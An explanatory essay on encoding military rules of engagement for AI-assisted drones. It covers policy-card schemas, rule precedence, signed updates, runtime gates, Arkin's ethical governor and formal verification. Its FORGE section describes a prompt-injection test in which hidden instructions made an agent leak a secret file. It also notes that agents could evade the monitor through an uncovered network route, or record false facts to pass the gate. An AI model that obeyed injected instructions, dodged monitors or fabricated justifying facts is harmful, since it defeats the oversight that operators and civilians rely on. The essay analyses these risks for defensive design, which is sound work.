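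Borrin's rule on civilian harm forbids any foreseeable harm, so unlike Arden's it doesn't require weighing harm against military advantage. But somebody still has to choose a cut-off for what counts as foreseeable, because an estimate is rarely exactly zero. For example, the software might predict 0.02 casualties, or about one for every 50 such attacks, and the cut-off determines whether the attack is allowed. It therefore sets how much risk fishermen bear, yet it could easily end up in a settings file that no commander has read.

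Policies on human control also use terms that no program can test, such as "appropriate". The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the British equivalent is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Vestner suggests using ROE to specify details such as the zones and tasks for which operators may use AI, and whether their control is direct, shared or supervisory. A program can test a requirement that an officer watch a minute of video and approve the target within the last 30 seconds, although this cannot show that the officer was paying attention.

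### The Policy Cards schema

Mavračić's policy card is the most developed public format for rules of this kind. It is a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. Its ten sections cover the card's version and owner, its scope, the policies behind it, the rules, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, procedures for changing the card, links to outside standards, and references.

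Each rule has an identifier, a subject, an action, a resource (the thing acted on), a condition and an effect (allow, deny or require escalation). These correspond closely to the parts of Arden's order. An exception must state its approver, reason and time limit. In Mavračić's banking example, a software agent may make a low-risk payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee. The agent must escalate if the customer's location looks wrong, and the card denies any payment to someone under sanctions.

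A low-risk payment of 2,500 to a known payee matches none of the paper's banking rules, and the paper gives no default for such cases. A payment of 500 with a suspicious location can match both "allow" and "escalate", and the paper gives no general order of precedence. A bank could tolerate these gaps for a while, but anyone encoding ROE would have to add both a default and an order of precedence. Mavračić leaves a formal definition of how software should evaluate the rules to future work.

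A validation program checks each card for missing sections, unknown effects and dates in the wrong order. It cannot check whether a rule is correct. In the printed schema, a condition is a string of text, so a card with a limit of 5 metres instead of 5 kilometres could pass. The schema also requires a version number but not an expiry date, and a military user would need to make the expiry date compulsory too.

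The paper's defence example takes up one paragraph and does not include the card. The card governs a mission-planning assistant for a coalition's drones. It bars the assistant from any autonomous use of force, makes it escalate target designations to a person, and requires it to avoid conflicts with friendly forces. On his company's website, Mavračić describes a card that seems to be the same one. There, the assistant plans surveillance of civilian infrastructure, and a person must approve take-off and changes of task. The planner would probably fall outside the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.

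The example shows that the schema can include such rules, but the paper reports no results from any drone. Mavračić offers the materials for research and education only and does not guarantee that they are suitable for safety-critical or operational use.

### Precedence and national caveats

Several rules may apply to one proposed action, so the gate needs an order of precedence. "Deny" should override "escalate", and "escalate" should override "allow", with the default applying only if no rule matches. This order fits the guidance from Cole and colleagues, under which commanders may restrict the ROE they receive but never exceed them. If the highest authority's rule took precedence instead, a superior's permission would override a subordinate's stricter limit. If the newest rule did, a junior commander's message could cancel a government's prohibition.

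This order makes exceptions awkward to write. Suppose Borrin denies any launch without a warning, and a separate rule allows such a launch in self-defence. The denial always overrides the permission, so the exception never takes effect. The drafter has to put the exception inside the prohibition, so that it denies the launch if nobody has given a warning *and* the officer is not acting in self-defence. Only the authority that issued the prohibition, or one above it, should be able to add an exception.

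Software can check orders for contradictions before a mission. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School report funded by the arms maker Raytheon, proposes writing mission orders in a form that both people and machines can read. The orders are then tested for logical coherence and run in simulation. In the report's hardest scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit a warship's signals. In one version, a robot swarm reacts at once and attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the other, the orders prevent an automatic counterattack and require a person to confirm the ship's identity. Both sets of orders could be logically coherent, so the coherence check alone would not prevent the attack.

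Coalitions add caveats, which are limits that a nation places on its own forces. Merging every nation's rules so that any denial wins would forbid actions that some of the forces are allowed to take. The handbook's sample table for a maritime coalition covers four nations and seven actions, including warning shots, disabling fire and several kinds of boarding. Merging its columns would forbid six of the seven actions, although Nation D's ships may carry out all seven, three of them with conditions. Cole and colleagues warn against this lowest common denominator. A commander would instead consult the table and send Nation D's ship.

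On the coastal watch, only one officer is in charge at a time, so the gate applies only one nation's rules. Merging the two nations' rules would be right if both nations' limits applied to the same launch. For example, if Borrin owned the drone and forbade anyone to fire its missiles near the coast, Arden's officer would have to obey that limit as well as Arden's rules.

### Versions, signatures and withdrawal

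ROE change during an operation, so each message in the handbook's format has a serial number and lists the new rules, the cancelled rules and all earlier rules that remain in force. A commander who has the latest message therefore has all the current rules.

However, people wrote the handbook's samples for other people, and they contain slips that could mislead software:

- The opening of a sample authorisation approves rule 20C, which was already in force, but the list below it approves 20D. Rule 20C covers force to accomplish the mission, while 20D covers force against those who interfere with it.
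- A sample message for implementing ROE has the subject line of an authorisation.
- In the coalition table, "YES" beside rule 23A means that a nation may fire warning shots. In the handbook's own list, rule 23A *prohibits* warning shots.

A staff officer would probably understand all three, but a program that looked up rule 23A by number would turn a permission into a prohibition. The software that loads ROE should reject any message whose parts disagree and send it back to the issuing headquarters, because a guess could wrongly permit or prohibit an action.

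The software must also verify who sent the message. A digital signature, a code made with a secret key, lets the receiver check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Each key should have limited powers. Arden's key should not be able to change Borrin's rules, and a local commander's key should only be able to tighten them. The loading software can enforce this for numbers, by accepting a change from 5 km to 7 km and rejecting one from 5 km to 3 km, but it cannot easily check whether a new definition of a hostile act is tighter than the old one.

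A valid signature doesn't prove that a rule is current. An enemy who recorded last week's message could transmit it again, and the signature would still be valid. The drone must reject any message with a lower serial number than the one it holds. A gap in the numbers should raise an alarm. Brutzman and colleagues suggest using a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, to confirm that messages have arrived in sequence and none is missing.

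Withdrawing a rule is harder than issuing one, because a drone that is out of contact will not receive the cancellation. An expiry time limits how long the drone can keep applying a cancelled rule. If Arden's rules ran for a week, a drone with a broken link could apply a cancelled permission for days, but if they expired at 07:00, it could do so only until the watch ends. Short expiry times also have a drawback, since a late renewal leaves a unit with its weapons locked. The operations centre should keep every old version of the rules so that investigators can establish which ones the gate was applying at the time of an attack.

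In the developer's hypothetical coalition mission, the drones receive the new ROE as a signed card, with "no code change, no redeployment, no downtime". Mavračić presents this speed as an advantage, which it would be if a government suddenly forbade attacks near a port. But a typing error would reach every drone just as fast. A sensible compromise would be to apply restrictions at once and hold any new permission until somebody has tested it against a set of standard cases.

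### Four rules and one proposed attack

Suppose the camera shows a boat dropping mines 12 km offshore, and the radar track matches. The officer on watch has seen the video and has radioed a warning, without reply. A fishing boat is nearby, and the software estimates 0.3 civilian casualties from an attack. Both nations have set the cut-off for expected harm at 0.01. Here are four rules from each side, with the result of proposing the same launch at 06:50 and at 07:10:

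| Rule | Arden | Result at 06:50 | Borrin | Result at 07:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | Allow if it is an enemy naval vessel or is laying mines, and the camera and another sensor confirm this | Allow | Allow if it is committing a hostile act and the officer has viewed the camera image | Allow |
| 2. Coast | Deny within 5 km | Does not apply | Deny within 10 km | Does not apply |
| 3. Civilian harm | Escalate to the coalition commander if the estimate is above 0.01 | Escalate | Deny if the estimate is above 0.01 | Deny |
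| 4. Warning | Deny if there was time to warn and nobody did | Does not apply | Deny if nobody has warned, except in self-defence | Does not apply |
| **Combined result** | | **Escalate** | | **Deny** |

Under Arden's rules, the coalition commander must now judge whether the expected harm is excessive. If the commander approves at 06:55, the gate should run all four rules again before the launch, because the fishing boat may have moved closer. The deadline is 06:59, because the fallback specification blocks launches in the last minute of a watch. If the answer comes at 07:02, Arden's rules have expired and Borrin's rules deny the attack.

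If the fishing boat leaves and the estimate drops below 0.01, the gate would allow the launch under both sets. If the software produces no estimate, Arden's rules should escalate and Borrin's should deny. Someone has to write this case into the rules, because a comparison with a missing number can make a program skip the rule. Skipping rule 3 would leave only the "allow" from rule 1.

### Who may write the rules

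Only a national authority, or the governing body of an international organisation with its members' agreement, can authorise ROE. Cole and colleagues usually expect operations or policy staff to draft them with help from lawyers, while Vestner, writing for the Lieber Institute, gives the main role to legal advisers. Mavračić wants compliance specialists to define the rules on a policy card, so that engineers only have to make the system conform. That division is too strict, since it took an engineer's question to reveal that "within 5 km" had several meanings. Whoever signs the ROE should also approve the encoded version, including the cut-offs. Because most commanders won't read code, they can instead review 20 sample cases with the gate's decision on each.

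The company that supplies the AI may also want to limit its use. In early 2026 this led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits, and Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon soon signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products.

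*Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises the Pentagon's position that it needs the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of its competitors. Another argument for this position is about authority, since commanders answer to a government for the use of force and a software company does not. The company also cannot see secret rules of engagement, and if it changed its terms during an operation, a unit could lose a tool it depended on.

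Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. The case for letting a supplier set limits is that it may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Rules of engagement also offer no protection if the government that writes them relaxes them, and those for an operation abroad would not restrain surveillance at home. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, shares the concern about reliability and argues that such weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants. Paul Scharre, who wrote the CNAS article, thinks armed forces need rules of their own because they want their weapons to work as intended. He blames slow adoption of AI on bureaucracy and procurement, not on ethics policies.

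Much of the dispute concerns who should make the final decision, but a supplier's usage limits and a commander's ROE are different kinds of rule. A usage limit is a condition of sale that covers one product in all of a customer's missions, while ROE cover one operation, whichever products the force uses. The supplier can enforce its limit by cutting off access or by training the model to refuse. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" has agreed not to object, but this doesn't give any officer authority to fire, so Borrin's officer would still be bound by the 10 km limit. Likewise, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop an officer from attacking the wrong boat.

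An officer selects every target on the coastal watch, so a ban of that kind probably wouldn't affect the drone. But a ban on ranking possible targets would affect the decision-support system ashore. If the supplier enforced it through the model, the list on the officer's screen might stop updating during a watch, and the officer couldn't find the reason in the gate's rules. The safety case should therefore record the supplier's limits as part of the operating envelope, and the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing them.

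## How the rules are enforced while the system acts

Encoded rules take effect only when something applies them to a particular command at a particular moment. On the coastal watch, the gate does this.

### One launch, from command to record

Take the boat that was dropping mines 12 km offshore, and suppose that the fishing boat nearby has left by 06:52. Arden's officer approves the target and sends a launch command. The command then goes through six steps, with illustrative numbers:

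1. Interception. The command reaches the drone over the satellite link, and the gate holds it. Neither the officer nor the mission software has any other route to the missile controls.
2. Collection of facts. The gate gathers the values its rules need, each with its source and age. The launch stays at least 11 km from the shore. The officer entered "laying mines" three minutes ago, and the radar track agrees. A search that finished four seconds ago found no other boat within 300 m. The casualty estimate has dropped to 0.004, and the officer's radio warning is on file.
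3. Rule evaluation. The gate runs every rule, even after one has matched, because a later denial would override an earlier permission. Arden's target rule returns "allow". The rules on the coast, civilian harm and warnings do not apply.
4. Verdict. The combined result is "allow". It covers this command only and expires after two seconds, so nobody can reuse it.
5. Execution or refusal. The gate powers the release circuit and passes the command on. After a "deny", the missiles would stay locked and the officer's screen would show which rule was responsible. After an "escalate", the gate would wait for the coalition commander's answer and then collect the facts again.
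6. Record. The gate stores the command, the facts, the version of the rules, the verdict and the time. It should write most of this before it releases the missile, because a crash could otherwise erase the only evidence.

All this takes a fraction of a second, but the missile takes about 20 seconds to arrive. A boat travelling faster than 15 m/s, or about 29 knots, could be outside the 300 m circle at launch and beside the target at impact. The gate therefore has to keep searching for other boats during the flight and divert the missile if one comes too close. It can divert the missile until five seconds before impact, and a boat at 20 m/s can travel 100 m in that time.

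### What the gate needs

A gate can evaluate its rules perfectly and still constrain nothing. To be useful, it has to meet four conditions.

Every relevant action must pass through the drone's gate, including launching a missile, unlocking one, steering it in flight and loading new rules. Engineers may also fit a connector for testing the release circuit on the ground, and this connector would bypass the gate if it still worked in the air. The decision-support system ashore is a bigger gap. If it labels a fishing boat as hostile and a warship fires on the boat, no command reaches the drone's gate, so a safety case for the whole mission thread would need a separate control on the warship.

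The AI model must not be able to alter the gate. On the drone, the gate could run on a separate processor whose memory the mission software cannot write to. The model can still influence the gate's decision through the facts it supplies, such as the label it gives a vessel, so the gate should get as many facts as possible from other sources. For example, it can read the drone's position directly from the navigation system.

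The rules must be authentic, so the gate should check signatures and serial numbers itself. If the mission computer did the checking, an attacker who controlled that computer could make it report that a forged file had passed.

Finally, the system must have a defined response to a failure of the gate itself. The coastal drone's fallback states cover a gate that stops running, but responding too slowly is also a failure, because a late verdict is based on old facts. If no verdict arrives within, say, 200 milliseconds, the launch should not go ahead.

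Computer scientists call this kind of component a reference monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to work that includes a 1972 planning study on computer security for the US Air Force. The military setting is therefore not new, although early reference monitors protected computer files.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor applied a similar idea to lethal force. He designed it for an autonomous weapon that would operate without an officer approving each target, and he and two colleagues built a prototype in 2009.

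The governor first turns sensor data into logical statements, such as "the target is a group of combatants" and "the target is in a cemetery". It compares these with a constraint set. Each entry in the set is either a prohibition or an obligation, and records whether it comes from the law of war or from the rules of engagement and whether it is currently active. The test is:

*permit force only if no active prohibition is violated and at least one active obligation is satisfied*

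If the constraint set contains no obligations, the weapon can never fire. This resembles the restrictive approach to ROE, under which anything the rules do not mention is unauthorised, but an obligation is stronger than a permission. Arden's rules permit an attack on a minelayer and leave the officer free to wait. Arkin's weapon had no officer to make that choice, so its orders had to state explicitly that the mission required force against a certain kind of target in a certain area. On the coastal watch, a permission and the officer's decision together take the place of that obligation.

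A target that passes this test goes to the collateral-damage step. The software searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians, their property and friendly forces. It accepts more harm for targets assigned a higher military necessity. If every combination would do too much harm, the governor withholds fire. A person must still supply the figures for necessity and acceptable harm.

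Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype in a robot simulator. In one scenario, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, a scene similar to a 2006 incident in which American forces did not fire on a Taliban funeral in Afghanistan. The governor blocked the attack because a prohibition protected the site. In another scenario, it allowed an attack after selecting a weapon and release position that limited nearby damage. These runs showed that the logic worked as designed on a few invented scenes. The simulation supplied the identities of the people and buildings, so the runs did not test whether the governor could tell a mourner from a fighter in camera images.

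### Instructions compared with a separate monitor

Unlike the AI systems Arkin had in mind, a language model takes orders in ordinary English, and the easiest way to give it rules is to write them into its instructions. The model must then recognize when a rule applies and choose an action that complies. Other text it reads, including text written by an enemy, may also change what it does. A gate blocks a forbidden action whatever the reason for the attempt, so it works even when the model fails to follow its rules.

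Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, their program for monitoring AI agents that can use tools such as email. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a document and send someone the summary. The document contained hidden instructions, presented as part of a mandatory audit, to send a top-secret file to an outside address. Without FORGE, the agent sent the file in all five trials, although its own instructions prohibited leaking data. With FORGE running, it leaked nothing in five trials and still completed an ordinary version of the task every time.

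FORGE records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The rule for the email test amounts to this:

*deny the email if it goes outside **and** untrusted material influenced it **and** it depends on secret material*

Influence passes from one event to the next, so if the untrusted document influenced a message and that message influenced the email, the second condition is met. FORGE handles precedence and defaults much as the coastal gate does.

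On the coastal watch, this record of influences would make it possible to enforce two rules that a gate receiving only the launch command could not. One rule could prevent a daylight and an infrared "confirmation" from counting as two when the record shows that both depend on one classifier. The other could block a launch if the officer approved it before the most recent loss of the link.

The main results were as follows. The middle column covers agents whose only defence was in their prompts, meaning the text they receive.

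| Test | Prompts only | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent: secret file leaked | 5 of 5 trials | 0 of 5 trials |
| Drug-safety agents: unauthorised uses of a database | 40 in 15 trials | 0 in 15 trials |
| Airline customer service: tasks completed correctly | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden instructions: attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

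The email test had the most dramatic result, but it used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and only five trials per setting. The airline test is more informative about strong models. It used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all of which had the airline's policy in their instructions both with and without FORGE. The monitor still blocked some actions, and the average success rate rose because the agents could correct their mistakes and try again, although Gemini's rate fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

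Giving the mission software the reason for a refusal can also lead it to record false information. If the gate reports that the radar search is out of date, the software can sensibly run another search, but if the gate reports that no warning has been recorded, the quickest remedy is to record one, whether or not anybody gave it. The software that proposes an attack should therefore be unable to write the facts that would justify it.

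The last row of the table shows how blocking actions reduces task completion. A stricter policy, which prohibited consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted material, cut the completion rate to 33.2%. That policy would be useless on the coastal watch, where all camera input would count as untrusted because the enemy uses the same sea. Excluding cases in which FORGE had blocked the harmful actions, the attacks that still succeeded against it worked through the agent's final written answer, which did not pass through the monitor. Similarly, the ranked list reaches a warship without passing through the drone's gate.

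Speed should not be an obstacle for a launch decision. With 32 agents running at once, the monitor's median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds, though a small processor on a drone would be slower. Time and uncertainty are a greater difficulty, because rules of engagement must handle both and FORGE's rules have no built-in way to do so. A developer can store the time of each approval and compare it with the clock, but must convert a classifier score of 0.81 to a plain "yes" or "no" before the rules can use it. All of these tests used office-style software, and none was a military trial.

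### Checking an action after it has begun

A robot's action can start safely and become dangerous, so *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring layer that continues to check a robot while it moves. The AI agent proposes an action from a catalogue of skills, which lists the permissions each skill needs, its level of risk and how to reverse it. The layer then allows, modifies, denies or escalates the proposal. Once the action is under way, the layer can let it continue, pause it, stop it, reverse it or hand control to a person.

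The coastal gate has no "modify" option. Such an option would suit the autopilot, because the gate could change a route that passes too close to neutral airspace, but it would suit a launch poorly, because a modified attack is no longer the one the officer approved. Reversal is also limited, since the closest equivalent for a launch is steering the missile into open water.

In its main test, which ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action and made it unsafe, the robot carried on in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Recovery succeeded in 90.7% of cases. Systems that checked a plan only before it started were about as good at stopping forbidden actions, but they detected none of the violations that arose later, while the layer detected 61.3%.

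That last figure says little about how well a real robot would detect danger. The simulation gave each detector a set probability of noticing a violation, which averaged 60%, so the result largely reproduces the setting. Qin and colleagues point out that a violation which lasts gives the detector more chances. If each check catches a violation with probability *s* and the checks are independent, the chance of catching it within *k* checks is:

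*1 − (1 − s)^k*

With *s* at 0.6, three checks would catch about 94% of violations. On the coastal drone, however, the checks might all depend on one camera. If salt on the lens makes the first check miss an approaching boat, the next two will probably miss it as well. The experiment does support checking during the action, since a system that stops checking at launch will miss every later change. Like FORGE, the layer has not been through a military trial.

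### A mission plan with an expiry date

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) presents the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design that includes military missions from the start. The architecture registers each AI system under a legally responsible person or organisation and attaches signed legal documents to it. A component called the legal interlock checks the system's actions against those documents, which for a military system can include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan.

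A planner would write the mission plan as an ordinary operation order and add programmable clauses to paragraphs where needed. Each clause states a condition, the action it permits or forbids, and any required notice. The officer who approves the plan signs the text and the clauses together, and the system's records name that officer as the person who set its limits. This would help with the problem from the previous section, in which a commander signs the ROE but an engineer chooses the cut-offs in a settings file.

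The worked example is a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an uncrewed aircraft conducts a search and rescue in the mountains. Before take-off, the aircraft receives four clauses of the rules, which run on dedicated hardware on board. This hardware checks each manoeuvre and blocks any that the clauses do not allow, whether or not the aircraft has a communications link. Two further clauses run on a server, which applies them to the aircraft's records when contact returns.

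The mission plan sets limits at which the authority lapses automatically, in case headquarters cancels the mission while the aircraft is out of contact. Arden's rules expire at 07:00 in much the same way. For weapons, the proposed architecture would limit the authority to a set period, area and classes of target.

Designers have to specify carefully what the aircraft in the mountains does next, because it still has to land somewhere after its permission to search has run out. Blycha and colleagues describe a cancellation as a "hardware stop", and designers have to list the functions it ends, as they do for an abort command.

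Two other features of the design would be worth copying. The first allows a machine-learning component to change an "allow" to a denial or an escalation, but never a denial to an "allow". On the coastal drone, a confident label of "fishing boat" could then block a launch, but a confident label of "attack craft" could not authorise one. The second allows a rule that two people, such as a commander and a legal officer, must approve a class of attack. Each person's system holds part of a digital key, and the attack cannot proceed until the parts are joined. Both parts have to reach the drone, so jamming could delay an urgent defence.

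The architecture is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues describe its guarantees as design claims that need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks. Their simulations are under way but have no results yet, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The closest tests they cite involve software that advises public servants. In about 12,600 scored answers, a layer of rules outside the model improved all four language models in the study, but the study's recommendations exclude autonomous action. These results support keeping rules outside the model, but the study did not test whether an aircraft would obey its clauses in flight.

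### What a proof about the gate covers

Testers can try the gate on thousands of launches and still miss a combination of conditions that makes it fail. Formal verification shows mathematically that a program satisfies a written property in every case the analysis covers.

The coastal gate is small enough for a program to check its verdict for every combination of test results. The previous section listed five tests for a launch, each with three possible results, such as "yes", "no" and "unknown", which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

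Sequences of events are harder. An officer might approve a target, lose the link, regain it and hand over the watch, all within two minutes. A technique called model checking explores every sequence that a model of the system allows and looks for one that breaks the property. For the distance rule, the property could be:

*□ (launch → d − e ≥ 5 km)*

The square means "always", so the gate may never release a missile when the stored distance *d*, less its possible error *e*, is under 5 km. Every proof about the gate comes with assumptions of this sort:

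| What a proof can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No launch goes ahead when the stored distance is too short | The stored distance and its margin of error are right |
| Every launch command in the design passes through the gate | The finished drone has no other route to the missiles |
| The rules always produce a verdict | The processor has power and executes the code correctly |
| No two rules contradict each other without an order of precedence | The rules express what Arden's government meant |

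The second row matters for the robot layer. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their checks, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, and most of the work lies in wiring the robot so that the assumption holds. The proof also does not show that the checks produce correct results. Palumbo and colleagues state similar conditions for FORGE, which must intercept every relevant action and use facts that accurately describe what happened. They also acknowledge that an agent could escape the monitor by opening a network connection that FORGE does not cover.

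The fourth row is a reason for caution when a language model translates written orders into formal rules, as FORGE allows. The translation may leave out a condition or add one that nobody ordered. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. These checks can catch an omission but cannot resolve an ambiguity in the original order.

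A small experiment shows how narrow a proved property can be. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot with a "consequence engine" that predicts the result of each possible action and removes the less ethical ones. In earlier trials with small physical robots, two robots played humans walking towards a hole, and another could save them by getting in their way. It saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

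Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scene on a five-by-five grid to make model checking possible. They proved for each human that if the robot believed the human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, it would never come to believe that the human had fallen into the hole. This property concerns the robot's beliefs, so it would hold even if a faulty sensor failed to report a fall. They could not prove the stronger property that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human.

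Even this result depended partly on chance. When both humans were in danger at once, the robot should have had to choose between them, which would have broken the property for one. On this grid the choice never arose, because the robot's first move always took it to the same corner, where the hole blocked its path to the second human. A robot that chose at random between equally good squares would have produced a different outcome. If the coastal team verified its gate only with the handover at exactly 07:00:00, it could similarly miss what happens when Borrin's officer logs in ten seconds late.

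## Rules that call for legal judgement

Suppose that every sensor on the coastal watch works perfectly. The gate knows where each boat is, how many people are aboard and what they are doing, and it evaluates its rules without a mistake. There is still an argument that an attack could pass the gate and be unlawful:

1. Some rules of engagement (ROE) and legal duties depend on open-ended evaluation, for example of whether civilian harm would be "excessive".
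2. A gate can test only conditions that somebody specified in advance.
3. So passing the gate does not establish that an attack is lawful.

The argument also requires that no conditions written in advance would match the evaluation in every case the gate handles. That may be false for a mission in which the hard cases never arise, so the argument is weaker for such missions.

For a rule-based gate, the second premise is true almost by definition. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) notes that the designer of such a system must choose its rules beforehand, so it handles unanticipated situations badly. A model trained to imitate lawyers' decisions might avoid this problem, but Zając (2023), in *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, doubts that lawyers and ethicists could yet supply enough correctly decided cases to train it.

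Nallur also wrote in 2020 that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack was proportionate. A current language model can produce a plausible assessment in seconds, but checking it is much harder, because where competent lawyers disagree there is no agreed answer to test it against.

The first premise holds only for some rules. According to the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, tax software reliably calculates what somebody owes, but abstract concepts that depend on context have proved very difficult to code. The hard cases below all involve such concepts.

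### Distinction

The principle of distinction can be simple to apply in many cases. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, argues that in a war between uniformed forces an attacker often needs only to recognise a tank, a jet fighter or an ammunition depot. Arden's rule about enemy naval vessels calls for the same kind of recognition.

A fisherman who helps the enemy is harder to classify. Under the law as summarised in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British campaign group Article 36, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Suppose the drone films a fisherman handing ten mines to the minelayer at 05:20. At 06:30 he is halfway home with an empty deck, and he made the same trip yesterday. Does his participation end when the mines leave his boat, when he reaches harbour, or not at all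 while he plans another delivery? A drafter could write "until he reaches harbour" into the rules, but that would be a legal ruling, and it would not cover someone who only sold the minelayer fuel.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, because the signals vary between countries and types of unit, and some are false. Suppose the minelayer's crew lower their flag and raise their hands, the drone turns away, and they go back to laying mines. Twenty minutes later they lower the flag again. The gate has perfect video of both occasions, but the video does not show whether the crew intend to surrender this time.

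*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law protects people who *clearly express* an intention to surrender, so attackers don't have to infer what someone privately intends. Machines can already recognise raised hands and dropped weapons. This is a good answer for ordinary cases, and a rule against firing at anyone with raised hands would be worth having, but it would also let this crew keep laying mines.

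A drone also cannot take prisoners. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, from DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, divides surrender into three stages, the attempt, its processing and its completion. A drone can do little more than witness the first. If no patrol boat comes to collect the crew, Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. The second round of minelaying might therefore not show that the first surrender was a trick.

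The law also protects fighters whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, if an attacker should recognise their condition. What an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available, so *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that the law requires more of an infantryman in a trench than of a pilot overhead. A drone that circles for an hour with perfect cameras may be held to a standard closer to the infantryman's. Suppose it films a bleeding man who has not moved for five minutes but could reach the lever that releases the mines with his good arm. The treaty does not specify how much remaining ability to do harm would make him a lawful target.

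### Proportionality

Zając divides the proportionality test into three steps, following earlier writers:

1. Estimate the harm to civilians. This is mostly physics, and commanders already use software for it. Zając would also count later deaths, such as those after a strike cuts off a city's electricity.
2. Assess the military advantage, meaning ground gained or enemy forces weakened. Its value depends on the commander's plan.
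3. Decide whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage.

Suppose that attacking the minelayer will certainly kill one fisherman and keep it from laying eight mines. The mines matter far more if the coalition intends to land a brigade through this channel tonight than if it intends to use another port, but the scene on camera is the same in both cases. Even after the commander has supplied the plan, somebody still has to weigh the fisherman's life against a delayed landing, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

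Comparing lives with lives is not much easier. Zając cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. By that standard, an American captain was just about within the limit in firing missiles at a house containing a mother and child so that two wounded soldiers could be taken to safety. Other philosophers might draw the line elsewhere. The legal scholar J. D. Wright proposes rating both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. This settles the extreme cases, but people can still disagree about what counts as "moderate".

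Writers also disagree about what to do in doubtful cases. Zając reports a reading on which the law forbids only clearly excessive attacks, which would allow a doubtful attack to go ahead. Adil Haque argues that, ethically, attackers should hold back unless an attack is clearly proportionate. A gate must return some verdict in doubtful cases, so whoever sets the default takes a side in this dispute, perhaps unknowingly. Under Arden's rule, the coalition commander decides.

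### Precautions

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose their methods to minimise civilian harm. On the coastal watch, a patrol boat could stop the minelayer without a missile, but it is 40 minutes away. The minelayer lays one mine every two minutes, so it would lay 20 more before the boat arrived. Whether waiting is feasible depends on how long the channel can stay closed and what else the patrol boat is needed for.

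A gate can usefully check that the officer watched the video and asked about patrol boats, but no finite list of checks is equivalent to "everything feasible". What is feasible also changes with the equipment. Zając points out that commanders can have an uncrewed weapon let the enemy shoot first, or sacrifice it, but could hardly ask either of a pilot. The coastal drone could therefore fly low over a doubtful boat for a closer look. A checklist copied from crewed aircraft would leave that out, but the coalition might lose its only drone if a rule always required it.

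### Hostile intent

Self-defence often depends on whether an attack is imminent. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) says that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires a soldier to understand the intentions behind a person's actions, which a robot could not do. The argument needs only the weaker claim that correct sensor readings can be consistent with both a fearful civilian and a threatening combatant.

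For example, a speedboat 1,500 m from a coalition ship is heading straight for it at 35 knots and would reach it in about 80 seconds. The boat has ignored two radio calls and is carrying fuel drums under a tarpaulin. The driver may be a smuggler racing home or may intend to blow up the ship, and the boat's speed, course, silence and cargo would be the same in both cases. A reasonable officer would also consider recent attacks, whether smugglers use this route, and whether the ship can turn away, and would weigh these differently on different days.

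### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

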